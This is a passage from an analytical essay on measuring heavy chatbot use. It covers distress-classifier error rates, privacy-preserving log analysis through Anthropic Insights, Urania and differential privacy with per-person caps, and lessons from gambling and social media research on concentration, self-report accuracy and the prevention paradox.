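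At such low rates, even small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users each week, false flags would make up most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially. It also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but that figure doesn't measure whether the system flagged the right users.

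The weekly figures count people flagged at least once, and OpenAI didn't break them down by amount of use. It would be much clearer whether signs of distress are concentrated among the heaviest users if the figures gave, for each band of weekly use, the number of people flagged, the share of their conversations flagged and the classifier's error rates.

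## Analysing chat logs while protecting privacy

Providers can use a classifier to analyse private conversations without having staff read them, but the results can still expose someone, even without a name. Anthropic tries to prevent this by removing identifying details and reporting only on large groups of conversations. Google has developed methods that add enough random noise to the results to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Both companies' systems treat each conversation as a separate unit, which complicates research on people who have hundreds of them.

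### How Anthropic Insights works

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights. A study using it starts with a sample of conversations and a list of questions about them. A simple program computes some of the answers, such as how many messages the user sent. Claude answers the other questions, such as what task the user is working on, under instructions to leave out names and other private details. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the system just counts how often each one occurs.

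The system converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses the standard k-means method to group similar answers into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details. In a final audit, a language model rates each description from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (could identify nobody) and removes clusters that contain private information. A 3 is acceptable, although it may narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

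Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A language model made these judgements too. It was right about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private examples were made by adding invented personal details to safe descriptions, and real users may reveal personal details less obviously.

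Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. The system also assigns each conversation to only one cluster per question. Someone who keeps the same conversation open for a month, and moves from discussing spreadsheets to discussing loneliness, might appear only under spreadsheets.

Sampling can also skew the data toward long conversations. In one of their two sampling methods, Tamkin and colleagues drew Claude's replies at random and then kept one copy of each conversation. A conversation with 200 replies was therefore nearly 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 2. This adds to the usual bias toward people who have many conversations.

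### What small-group suppression costs

Discarding small clusters protects people but removes a lot of information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and other identifying strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When cluster descriptions included quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one string. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering standard identifiers stopped the leaks, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

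Mehta set a minimum number of conversations per cluster, so one very active person could have filled a cluster alone. Anthropic also sets a minimum number of accounts, which prevents this unless the person has several.

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number. If a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

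### Independent research without the transcripts

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, but Anthropic ran the system, and the teams never saw the text of the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the research only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, confidential business information and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found.

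Anthropic's staff still had the final say over which results to share. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, including descriptions of how people had evaded Claude's safeguards, and told the teams why. No study included business accounts, which probably belong to many of the heaviest productive users. METR's sample of coding conversations came only from people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

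Two studies report results about conversations rather than individual people. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of conversations. Early results from Oxford suggest that Claude's warmth and users' positive feelings tend to occur together.

Badly worded questions caused the most trouble. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every attempt by an outside team would have made the pilot unworkable. The teams tested their questions on WildChat instead. WildChat skews toward casual and creative use, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

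A question that requires an answer for every conversation is especially risky. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude toward running, and Claude infers that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it. If the question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will likewise find something wrong. Allowing "nothing notable" as an answer helps, but the instructions for describing clusters also favor naming harms clearly, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy".

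Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics and that its original tests didn't cover judgments about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. Studies of attachment and distress depend on those judgments. The company also advises against using the size of open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

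### The audit and the dispute over safety

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should improve privacy but will make small groups harder to study.

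The audit tested one release against Anthropic's threat model, a written account of the attacks the system should withstand. In it, Anthropic assumes that combining studies reveals little about anyone, because each study has its own random sample and dates. Anthropic says it would have to revisit the threat model if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the system would protect privacy in longitudinal research, which would be the most useful kind for understanding heavy use.

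In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic chats on a local copy of Anthropic's system. The share was lower when the copy processed more chats. The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic and did not attack its live system.

Anthropic accepts that someone could tamper with a study's data but thinks it would take far too much effort for what they would gain. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Because the sample is drawn at random from a huge number of conversations, it would include few that the outsider had planted, and the results would still have to pass automated and human review. Anthropic thinks a dishonest researcher could do damage only through the study's design, which it checks.

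Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access gives researchers and their acquaintances both inside knowledge and a motive, a combination the audit didn't consider. In their view, the system's privacy now depends mainly on how much activity an attack would need, and they cite claims that malicious users already operate at that scale. They want auditors to assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop its competing system, but that doesn't affect whether the attack works.

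Anthropic's case seems strong for a single release about programming or office work, and nobody has shown that the system exposed a real person. The case is much weaker for a monthly study of people in distress, because the dates would be predictable, the same people would appear each time, and an abusive partner or a blackmailer would have far more reason to try to expose someone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

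Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a published result, whatever else the reader knows and however clever they are. Let M be a method that includes some randomness, x and x′ two datasets that differ by one record, and E any set of possible results. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every E. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The δ allows a small extra probability on top, and it should be tiny.

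A provider that wants to publish how many conversations were about divorce can add a random number, positive or negative, to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count will be off by 10 on average. That hardly matters if the true count is 40,000, but it makes a count of 6 useless.

### How Urania works

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system modelled on Clio. As in Clio, a language model summarizes each conversation, and the program converts the summary into numbers. A noisy version of k-means then finds cluster centers, and each conversation is assigned to the nearest center. The program adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.

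Urania differs most from Clio in how it describes the clusters. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. That model never sees a conversation or a summary, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognize private details.

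Each noisy step uses part of a privacy budget, and the ε values add up. On a public collection of chats, Liu and colleagues found that Urania captured 72% of the topics in a non-private version at the loosest setting they tested but only 8% at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting wasn't very strict, because clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts used a combined ε of 4, which allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 55 (e^4).

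A language model rated the private descriptions above the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons. But when it scored them separately, both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparisons are weak evidence that either set was useful.

Much stronger privacy guarantees are possible with a lot of data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They reported about 830 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling from a larger pool of conversations probably helped, since it leaves readers unsure whether any particular conversation was in the data.

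### A conversation or a person?

Urania's unit of protection is a single conversation. Liu and colleagues define neighboring datasets as ones that differ by one conversation, and they leave protecting everything a person wrote to future work. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania therefore has no fixed limit on what its results can reveal about a user. The Gemini study also used a single conversation as its unit, although its introduction refers to protecting "the privacy of individual users".

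The difference is enormous for heavy users. Removing a person with k conversations means removing k records, and each removal can multiply the probability of a result by e^ε. The guarantee for the whole person is therefore kε. With ε = 0.1 per conversation, the invented population from the first section would get these guarantees:

| Conversations held | ε for the whole person | Largest possible change in a result's probability |
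|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 500 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

An ε of 50 gives no guarantee of practical value. The results won't necessarily expose someone with 500 conversations, but the guarantee no longer rules it out. A nonzero δ grows even faster than ε as the number of conversations increases. At the Gemini study's limit of ε = 0.04 per conversation, a person with 25 eligible conversations would still have a reasonable guarantee, with a total ε of 1, but for a person with 500 it would weaken to an ε of 20.

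### Caps on each person's contribution

Protecting all of a person's data usually requires a cap on how many records each person contributes. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that no finite amount of noise can hide unlimited contributions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a simple approach, selecting at most a fixed number of each person's records before the analysis. The noise must then be large enough to hide that many records at once. For a count with ε = 0.1 per person, the average error is ten times the cap.

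| Cap per person | Conversations counted | Share held by the top 1% | Average noise in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,600 | 58% | 5,000 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 5% | 200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

A cap of 20 conversations per user keeps every conversation from the nine-tenths of the invented population who had 2 each and from the next group, who had 20 each, but it discards 96% of the heaviest users' conversations. Their share of all conversations drops from 58% to about 5%. A reader who didn't know about the cap would conclude that use was spread fairly evenly.

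Automatic caps can be even lower. Cheu and colleagues describe a Google system that processes encrypted uploads on secure hardware. When no limit is specified, the system sets one near the 83rd percentile of contributions. It currently protects one upload at a time, though Google plans to let analysts protect everything a user contributes in a week. If the system capped conversations per person at the 83rd percentile in the invented population, the cap would be 2, and the top 1% of people would account for exactly 1% of the counted use.

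Large services can use higher caps because the noise doesn't grow with the number of users. With a million people in the same proportions, a cap of 500 would add an average error of 5,000 to a total of 8.6 million, which is negligible. But an error of that size would be larger than the entire count for a topic that came up in only 2,000 conversations.

The choice of which conversations to keep also matters. If someone had 500 conversations, five of them during a crisis, a random selection of 20 would include at least one of the five less than 19% of the time. Razeghi instead scales down each person's total contribution across a fixed list of topics. This preserves the person's mix of topics, but with a limit of 20, someone who wrote about loneliness 500 times looks the same as someone who did so 20 times. Razeghi tested person-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which are much less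 personal than chats.

### What heavy-use research loses

Privacy thresholds remove rare groups first. The Gemini study dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that minimum would exclude any pattern that occurred in fewer than one conversation in 5,000. If signs of psychosis or mania occurred in 0.01% of conversations, the share OpenAI reported for messages, the sample would contain about 25 such conversations and the report would omit them. Anthropic also suppresses small overlaps between clusters, so a report might cover loneliness and very long conversations separately but omit their overlap.

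Neither system reports which conversations came from the same person, so researchers can't tell whether someone's use escalated, or whether one account produced most of a cluster of distressing conversations. Comparing reports from different months doesn't solve this, because the users change and the clusters may not match.

Researchers also can't link the results to surveys, as OpenAI did for about 400 people in its study of emotional engagement.

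The most serious loss may be that outside researchers can't check the labels, since this affects every other result. If a report labels 3% of conversations as showing dependence on Claude, they can't read twenty of them to find out whether the users were desperate or joking. Differential privacy limits what a false label can reveal about someone, but it doesn't help researchers find or correct the error.

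### Three ways to keep more of the evidence

A secure research environment is a set of computers on which approved researchers can analyze records but can't take them away. Staff check every table before researchers can take it out. National statistics offices have long used this arrangement for sensitive records such as tax and health data.

Anthropic already does something similar when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. It turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and a few authorized staff can trace results to accounts and review flagged conversations. So the technology for following individuals exists, and the harder problems are permission and trust. Outside researchers in such an environment could check labels and read a conversation in the context of the previous six months. They would need informed consent from the people whose messages they read.

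Linked pseudonymous records replace each account name with a code. A researcher might get one row per conversation, with the code, date, length and classifier labels but no text. Researchers can use the code to follow a person over time. An independent organization could also use it to attach survey answers without telling the researchers or the provider who gave them.

Records of when people used a chatbot can identify them even after their names are removed. A colleague who knows that someone spent one week in the hospital and another without internet access may find that only one record has gaps in both weeks. The heaviest users are easiest to recognize because so few people have similar patterns of use. Rounding times to the nearest day reduces the risk, but it also hides whether someone was talking to a chatbot at three in the morning.

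Person-level summaries go further and reduce each user's history to one row that records hours per month, active days, the number and share of flagged conversations, and perhaps the change since the previous quarter. Researchers could analyse the rows in a secure environment, and the provider would publish only tables.

| Method | Can follow individuals | Can link to surveys | Can check labels | Main privacy risk |
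|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights or Urania | No | No | No | Unusual details in a description, or weak protection for people with many conversations |
| Secure research environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers read private text |
| Linked pseudonymous records | Yes | Yes | No | Patterns of use reveal who someone is |
| Tables of person-level summaries | Only changes calculated in advance | Only before release | No | Small groups, unless the provider adds noise |

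Published tables that count people rather than conversations avoid the problem with caps. For example, a table could group users by hours of use and split each group into people with and without a flag for distress. Each person would be counted in exactly one cell, however many conversations they had. Removing someone would change one count by one, so adding random noise with an average size of 10 to each cell would give an ε of 0.1 covering all of a person's conversations. The heaviest users would still have their own group.

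This works for rare outcomes only if the service is large enough. With a million users, the top 1% is 10,000 people. If 3% of them were flagged, the table would show about 300, give or take about 10. OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania is 0.07%. At that rate, the true count would be 7, too few to distinguish from the noise. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same percentage of the top 1% would be 8,400 people. OpenAI could therefore add the missing breakdown by amount of use to its weekly figures, with a strong privacy guarantee for each person, but nobody could use the table to find someone who needed help.

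Repeated releases weaken the privacy guarantee. Twelve monthly tables, each with an ε of 0.1, would give a total ε of 1.2 for someone who appeared in all of them. A provider also has to choose the columns in advance and may leave out ones that matter.

An artificial table could make that choice less restrictive. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) turn a collection of texts into a table whose rows describe no real record but approximately preserve the relationships between columns. Their method protects individual records, so it would protect people if each record summarized one person. Researchers could then ask whether late-night use and distress are associated, even if the provider hadn't planned for that question. The privacy threshold might still remove uncommon categories. Chen and colleagues use a language model to suggest what may be missing, but it can suggest only predictable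 categories.

The classifier's mistakes affect all of these tables. A provider could reduce that problem by asking a few hundred of its heaviest users to let researchers read some of their conversations in a secure environment. The researchers would measure the classifier's error rates on those conversations and use them to correct the tables for everyone else. People who agreed might write differently from those who refused, but a check on real heavy users would still be better than one on WildChat.

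## Heavy use and harmful use: evidence from gambling and social media

A complete record of who uses a chatbot most doesn't show how many of those people are worse off for it. Gambling researchers have studied the same problem for decades, and they have good data on how much people bet because online betting companies record every transaction. Social media researchers have mostly had to ask people about their habits. Research in both fields gives some idea of how much overlap there might be between the heaviest chatbot users and those with problems, although neither comparison fits chatbots very well.

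### How much of the money comes from the top

Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed a year of transactions from 139,152 accounts at seven companies in Britain. They used a stratified sample with extra frequent gamblers, weighted to represent 10.2 million accounts. The table ranks accounts by the total amount they bet in the year to June 2019:

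| Accounts | Minimum bet in the year | Share of all money bet | Share of the companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 57.7% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 96.2% | 89.2% |

The bottom half of accounts brought in 0.5% of revenue. But the top 20% includes many people who don't gamble much. Someone at the bottom of that group would typically have lost around £100 over the year, because most of the money people bet comes back to them as winnings.

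Gambling losses are less concentrated in Norway. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024), in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, studied a random sample of 39,995 customers of Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling monopoly. The overall Gini coefficient was 0.65, and the top 1% accounted for 17.9% of losses. Norsk Tipping doesn't let anyone lose more than 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, which reduces concentration at the top. But the gap between the countries can't be attributed to regulation alone, because 90% of the customers with losses had played Norsk Tipping's main lottery, which few people play for large sums, and the two studies ranked customers differently.

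The Norwegian figures also show that a game isn't necessarily riskier because its losses are concentrated among a few players. For Keno, a daily lottery, the top 1% of players accounted for 38% of losses, but the average player lost only 866 kroner in the year. For Belago, a gambling machine found in bingo halls, the top 1% accounted for less than 6%, but the average player lost 8,153 kroner, more than on any other game. Ranking the games by concentration alone would put Belago among the safest. Its losses were less concentrated because it has its own monthly loss limit, which kept the heaviest players' losses closer to everyone else's.

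Forrest and McHale make the same point with an invented example. The Gini coefficient is 0 whether 1,000 customers each spend £2 a week or £200 a week. A chatbot study that reports the top 1%'s share of minutes should therefore also report how many minutes those people spend.

### Stakes, losses and winners

The British table has separate columns for money bet and revenue because the two can differ greatly. Someone who bets £10 twice and breaks even has staked £20 and lost nothing. The most active gamblers tend to lose less per pound staked, which is why the top 1% placed 57.7% of the stakes but supplied 37.4% of the revenue. In an earlier study of online sports bettors that Forrest and McHale discuss, the rank correlation between total stakes and net losses was only 0.50.

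Winners also complicate estimates of how much revenue comes from the biggest losers. About one British account in ten finished the year ahead. Suppose two of a company's ten customers lose £100 each, seven lose £5 each and one wins £60. The company keeps £175, so the two biggest losers account for 114% of its revenue. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid such results. A study of a Canadian online casino counted winners as having lost nothing, which would reduce the share in this example to 85%. But this method treats a wealthy regular who wins a jackpot the same as someone who spent nothing. Rossow and colleagues left net winners out of their main analysis. Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by the amount staked instead, which kept heavy gamblers in the top group even if they won.

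Measured concentration also depends on the period studied. At the Canadian casino, the top fifth of customers provided about 80% of revenue in a month but 92% over a year. A month is too short to distinguish someone who plays twice a year from someone who plays a little every week.

Minutes and messages are much more like a gambler's stakes than losses, because they measure how much a person used a chatbot but not how the use affected them. Some of the heaviest users benefit, such as a programmer who finished a month's work in a week. If others lost sleep and friends over the same number of hours, the average effect for the group could be close to zero even though almost everyone in it was affected.

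### What bettors remember

Surveys can ask about outcomes, but people are often wrong about amounts. Heirene, Wang and Gainsbury (2021), in *Accuracy of Self-Reported Gambling Frequency and Outcomes*, sent a survey to 40,000 customers of an Australian betting site, asking how much they had won or lost over the past 30 days and how many bets they had placed. They then compared the answers with the site's records. According to Forrest and McHale, only 4.1% of 514 respondents came within 10% of their true result, and they were almost as inaccurate about the number of bets.

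The 10% margin is strict for anyone who nearly broke even, since a person who lost $5 and reported losing $6 counts as wrong. Still, customers only had to remember one month on one website. *How accurate are self-reports?* (2026), a conference paper, compares a Finnish population survey with the records of the gambling company Veikkaus, and its subtitle describes self-reports as "Not very" accurate.

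Errors that cancel out across a whole sample can still seriously distort a study of its top 1%. Rossow and colleagues note that high spenders typically underestimate their losses, which would make spending look less concentrated than it is. Researchers comparing heavy gamblers with everyone else would also put some of the people who lose the most in the wrong group.

### Big spenders and people with gambling problems

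The best evidence on overlap comes from a Finnish survey that asked people about both their spending and their problems. Grönroos, Kouvonen and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure*, found that 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. These people spent at least €40 a week. A 14-item questionnaire identified the respondents with gambling problems:

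| Weekly spending | Gamblers | With a gambling problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 or more | 255 | 73 | 29% |
| €10 to €39.90 | 1,179 | 56 | 5% |
| Less than €10 | 4,204 | 30 | 0.7% |

The top spenders were about 18 times as likely as everyone else to have a gambling problem, but 71% of them didn't have one. They included only 46% of the problem gamblers (73 of 159), so a study that recruited only top spenders would have missed more than half of the people with a problem.

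The true overlap may be larger, because people reported their own spending, and errors would have put some of them in the wrong row. Spending in euros also doesn't account for what people can afford. A surgeon might never miss €40 a week, while €9 could be a serious loss to someone living on benefits. Hours with a chatbot have the same weakness, since a retired person can spare far more time than a single parent with two jobs.

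Researchers also disagree about how much of the industry's income comes from people with gambling problems. The Finnish figure was 18.8%, and Grönroos and colleagues cite earlier estimates from 14% to 52%. The share depends heavily on the game and is usually lower for lotteries than for gambling machines.

### The prevention paradox

Most harm can fall outside the heaviest group of users even if that group runs a much higher risk, as in the invented example in the first section. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox. Suppose 10% of the heaviest 1% of chatbot users come to harm, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 100 cases would be in the top group and 495 outside it. The heaviest users would have 20 times the risk but only about 17% of the cases.

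More generally, if a fraction p of users belongs to the heavy group, and their risk is R times everyone else's, the group's share of all cases is

pR / (pR + 1 − p).

| Risk compared with everyone else | Share of cases in the top 1% | Share of cases in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 18% |
| 10 times | 9% | 53% |
| 20 times | 17% | 69% |
| 100 times | 50% | 92% |

The top 1% would need about 100 times the risk of other users to account for half of the cases. This is a good reason not to rely only on measures aimed at the top, such as calls to high-spending gamblers. But those measures are efficient. In the example, checking on the top group would find one case for every 10 people, compared with one for every 200 among the rest.

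Counting cases also treats them all as equally serious. If each case in the top group did five times as much damage, that group would account for about half of the total harm. Some people would also have been distressed without any chatbot. If that were true of 0.5% of users at every level of use, all 495 cases outside the top group would have happened anyway, and the heaviest users would account for every case that chatbots caused. Only causal evidence, such as results from deactivation experiments, can show how many cases chatbots caused in each group.

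The paradox also depends on how risk rises with use. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, found seven studies of this question. Five mostly reported that risk stayed low until gambling became heavy and then climbed steeply, which would concentrate cases of harm among the heaviest gamblers. The other two found that risk rose steadily from the start, or rose early and then levelled off.

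Kesaite and colleagues give the two more weight, because the steep curves may come from how researchers drew the charts. If each day of gambling per month adds the same risk, a chart that spaces "one day", "four days" and "every day" equally will still rise steeply at the end, because the last step adds 26 days and the one before it only three. Chatbot surveys with answers such as "once a day" and "multiple times a day" can lead to the same mistake.

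Kesaite and colleagues also found support for the idea that gambling problems rise and fall with the total amount of gambling in a population. After Norway stopped slot machines from taking banknotes in 2006, young people gambled less often at every level, from light to heavy, and fewer had gambling problems. Nobody has shown that chatbot use follows the same pattern, but if it does, a new feature that makes everybody talk a little longer could matter more than any change among the heaviest 1% of users. That possibility is a reason to keep measuring ordinary users as well.

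### Reported and logged screen time

Social media researchers relied on people's own estimates of their screen time until phone and app logs made it possible to check them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared estimates with logs. Self-reported use had a correlation of about 0.38 with logged use, and scores on problematic-use questionnaires had a correlation of only about 0.25 with logged use.

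A correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use is far too weak to identify the heaviest users, though it may be enough to show that people who report more use do use more on average. In a simple model where both measures follow bell curves with that correlation, only about 8% of the top 1% by reported use would also be in the top 1% by logged use.

It is hard to tell whether heavy users misjudge their time more than others do. Suppose reported and logged use have the same average and spread, and the correlation between them is 0.38. People whose logged use is two standard deviations above average will typically report use only 0.76 standard deviations above it, so heavy users seem to underestimate. But if researchers identify heavy users by their reports, people who report use two standard deviations above average will typically have logged use only 0.76 standard deviations above it,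 so heavy users seem to overestimate. Both results follow from the weak correlation, and neither shows that heavy users have worse memories.

A study should therefore state which measure it used to define heavy users. It should also give errors in both minutes and percentages, because an error of one hour is about 11% for someone who spends nine hours a day with a chatbot and 300% for someone who spends twenty minutes.

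### Questionnaires that count enthusiasm as a symptom

Most questionnaires on problematic social media use borrow their criteria from research on drugs and alcohol and combine the answers into a single score. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), which draws on an international survey of schoolchildren, challenges this approach. Some signs of drug addiction, such as thinking about the activity a lot or doing more of it than before, are also signs of a new hobby.

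Chatbot questionnaires have the same problem. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes at least seven. PUCAI-6, for example, has six items, each scored from 1 to 5. They cover preoccupation, loss of control, use to improve one's mood, tolerance (wanting more and more), discomfort without the chatbot, and conflict with the rest of life.

A novelist who thinks about her chatbot all day, uses it more every month, turns to it when she feels low and would hate to lose it could score 5 on four items and 1 on loss of control and conflict, for a total of 22. Someone who can't stop and is about to lose his job could score 5 on those two items and 3 on the other four, which also makes 22. The total therefore doesn't distinguish heavy use from harmful use. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting loss of control and impairment separately, and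 by not classifying anyone as a problematic user based on the other items alone.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies published up to mid-2025 and found even more basic problems. Researchers had adapted questionnaires about smartphones, computers and social media, and one study used items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first could indicate lost control, the second describes affection, and the third might just mean ChatGPT is good at finding information.

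Many studies also measured something other than what they were meant to measure. Sixteen of the 37 treated the problem as addiction or compulsive use, but Dagnino and colleagues judged that only seven of those had items that fit that description. The items in one scale were labeled "functional dependence" but mostly measured trust in the chatbot's answers.

Vasiliu warns of circular reasoning when researchers write questions by replacing "gambling" or "smartphone" with "AI". People's answers will look like addiction whether or not chatbots are addictive in the same way, so a high score isn't evidence that they are.

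### From 17% to 33%

Estimates of how many people have a problem with AI use vary. Among the studies Vasiliu reviews, one of Chinese adolescents classified 17.1% as dependent on AI, and 24.2% a semester later. Another found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe.

Part of the increase in the percentage of adolescents in China who counted as dependent could reflect who dropped out, since the sample shrank from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys. If the percentages refer to everyone surveyed each time, the number of dependent adolescents rose by only 7%, from about 867 to 930.

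The Zimbabwean study reported an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day under the heading of compulsive checking. That count is weak evidence of compulsion, because a student could easily reach it in one evening of homework. The students may still have had a problem, since many said they had tried to use AI less and failed.

The two studies cannot be compared because they differ in participants' age, country and questionnaire. How people take a survey can also affect the results. GambleAware, a British charity, published a comparison of eight gambling surveys that asked broadly the same questions. Those conducted mainly online gave consistently higher estimates of harm than those that were part of face-to-face interviews. People may admit more when no interviewer is present, or online surveys may attract more people with problems.

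None of the chatbot figures measures the share of people with a recognized disorder, because neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes a disorder for chatbot use. The figures are also a poor guide to the heaviest users. Dagnino and colleagues found that more than half of their 37 studies recruited college or university students, and almost all relied on questionnaires. A student who worries about relying on ChatGPT for essays may score high on such a questionnaire without using it for more than half an hour a day.

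### Whether anyone has shown addiction or attachment

Researchers disagree about whether addiction is the right concept for heavy chatbot use. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) rejects "ChatGPT addiction" as a construct. In Vasiliu's summary, the paper argues that studies have not convincingly shown that users lose control, suffer distress or become less able to function, and that new technologies often provoke moral panics. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that a behavioral-addiction framework can help explain how intensive use might destabilize vulnerable people. This article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so its argument is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

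There is also little evidence of attachment in the strict sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo that covered 12 studies. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, seek it out when distressed, feel safe enough to explore because of it, and suffer when separated from it. Impram and Szabo concluded that the studies showed meaningful connections with robots and chatbots but did not demonstrate attachment or a distinct addiction.

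Failing to demonstrate something doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Impram and Szabo describe their set of studies as non-exhaustive, and they had to reconstruct it because the original search records had not survived. Their conclusion is a good reason to stop treating a high score as a diagnosis, but a much weaker reason to dismiss someone who has stopped sleeping.

Vasiliu proposes looking for loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance and continued use despite known harm. These signs are closer than preoccupation or tolerance to what most people would call a problem, though emotional reliance alone may be harmless. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and a central way of coping for another.

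The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* offers a more testable distinction, proposing that the danger lies in being unable to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, rather than in the strength of the bond. Researchers could measure both before a company retires a model, then see which better predicts how people sleep, work and feel three months later. If inability to adapt did not improve on predictions from bond strength alone, they could drop the idea.

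### Where the comparisons break down

The size of a gambler's losses gives researchers a rough first idea of the harm, because a loss is a cost even to people who can easily afford it and regard it as the price of an evening's entertainment. Chatbot logs contain no equivalent measure. An hour with a chatbot might be harmful, enjoyable or part of someone's job, so researchers have to find out what the time replaced.

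Social media use is in some ways closer to chatbot use than gambling is, since people mainly spend time on both rather than money. But a feed mostly shows what other people have posted, while a chatbot answers what the user has just written. Vasiliu suggests that chatbots could be especially compelling because their response is immediate and guaranteed, whereas social media feedback is unpredictable. The same review also describes a theory that chatbots are compelling because their answers are unpredictable, like slot machine results. If both predictability and unpredictability count as evidence of addictive design, the comparison would fit any result, so researchers need experiments that vary one feature at a time.

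Chat text also reveals far more than a betting record. The British companies supplied casino play as totals for each 15 minutes, which was enough for Forrest and McHale to calculate stakes and losses. A social media log can add what a person looked at and liked. A chat log may include why someone is awake at three in the morning, their attempts to stop and what their partner said about it. Researchers may therefore be able to find loss of control described in people's own words, which gambling researchers can't do from account data. This detail also makes the records much more dangerous if they leak, and much harder for a company to justify sharing.

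### Who earns from heavy use

British gambling companies got 37% of their revenue from 1% of accounts, so they have a lot to lose if those customers cut back. But if a chatbot company charged everyone in the invented population of 1,000 the same monthly fee, the ten heaviest users would account for 1% of its revenue and 58% of its conversations, each of which costs money to run. The company would have a reason to limit their use, although it would still want everyone to come back often enough to keep paying.

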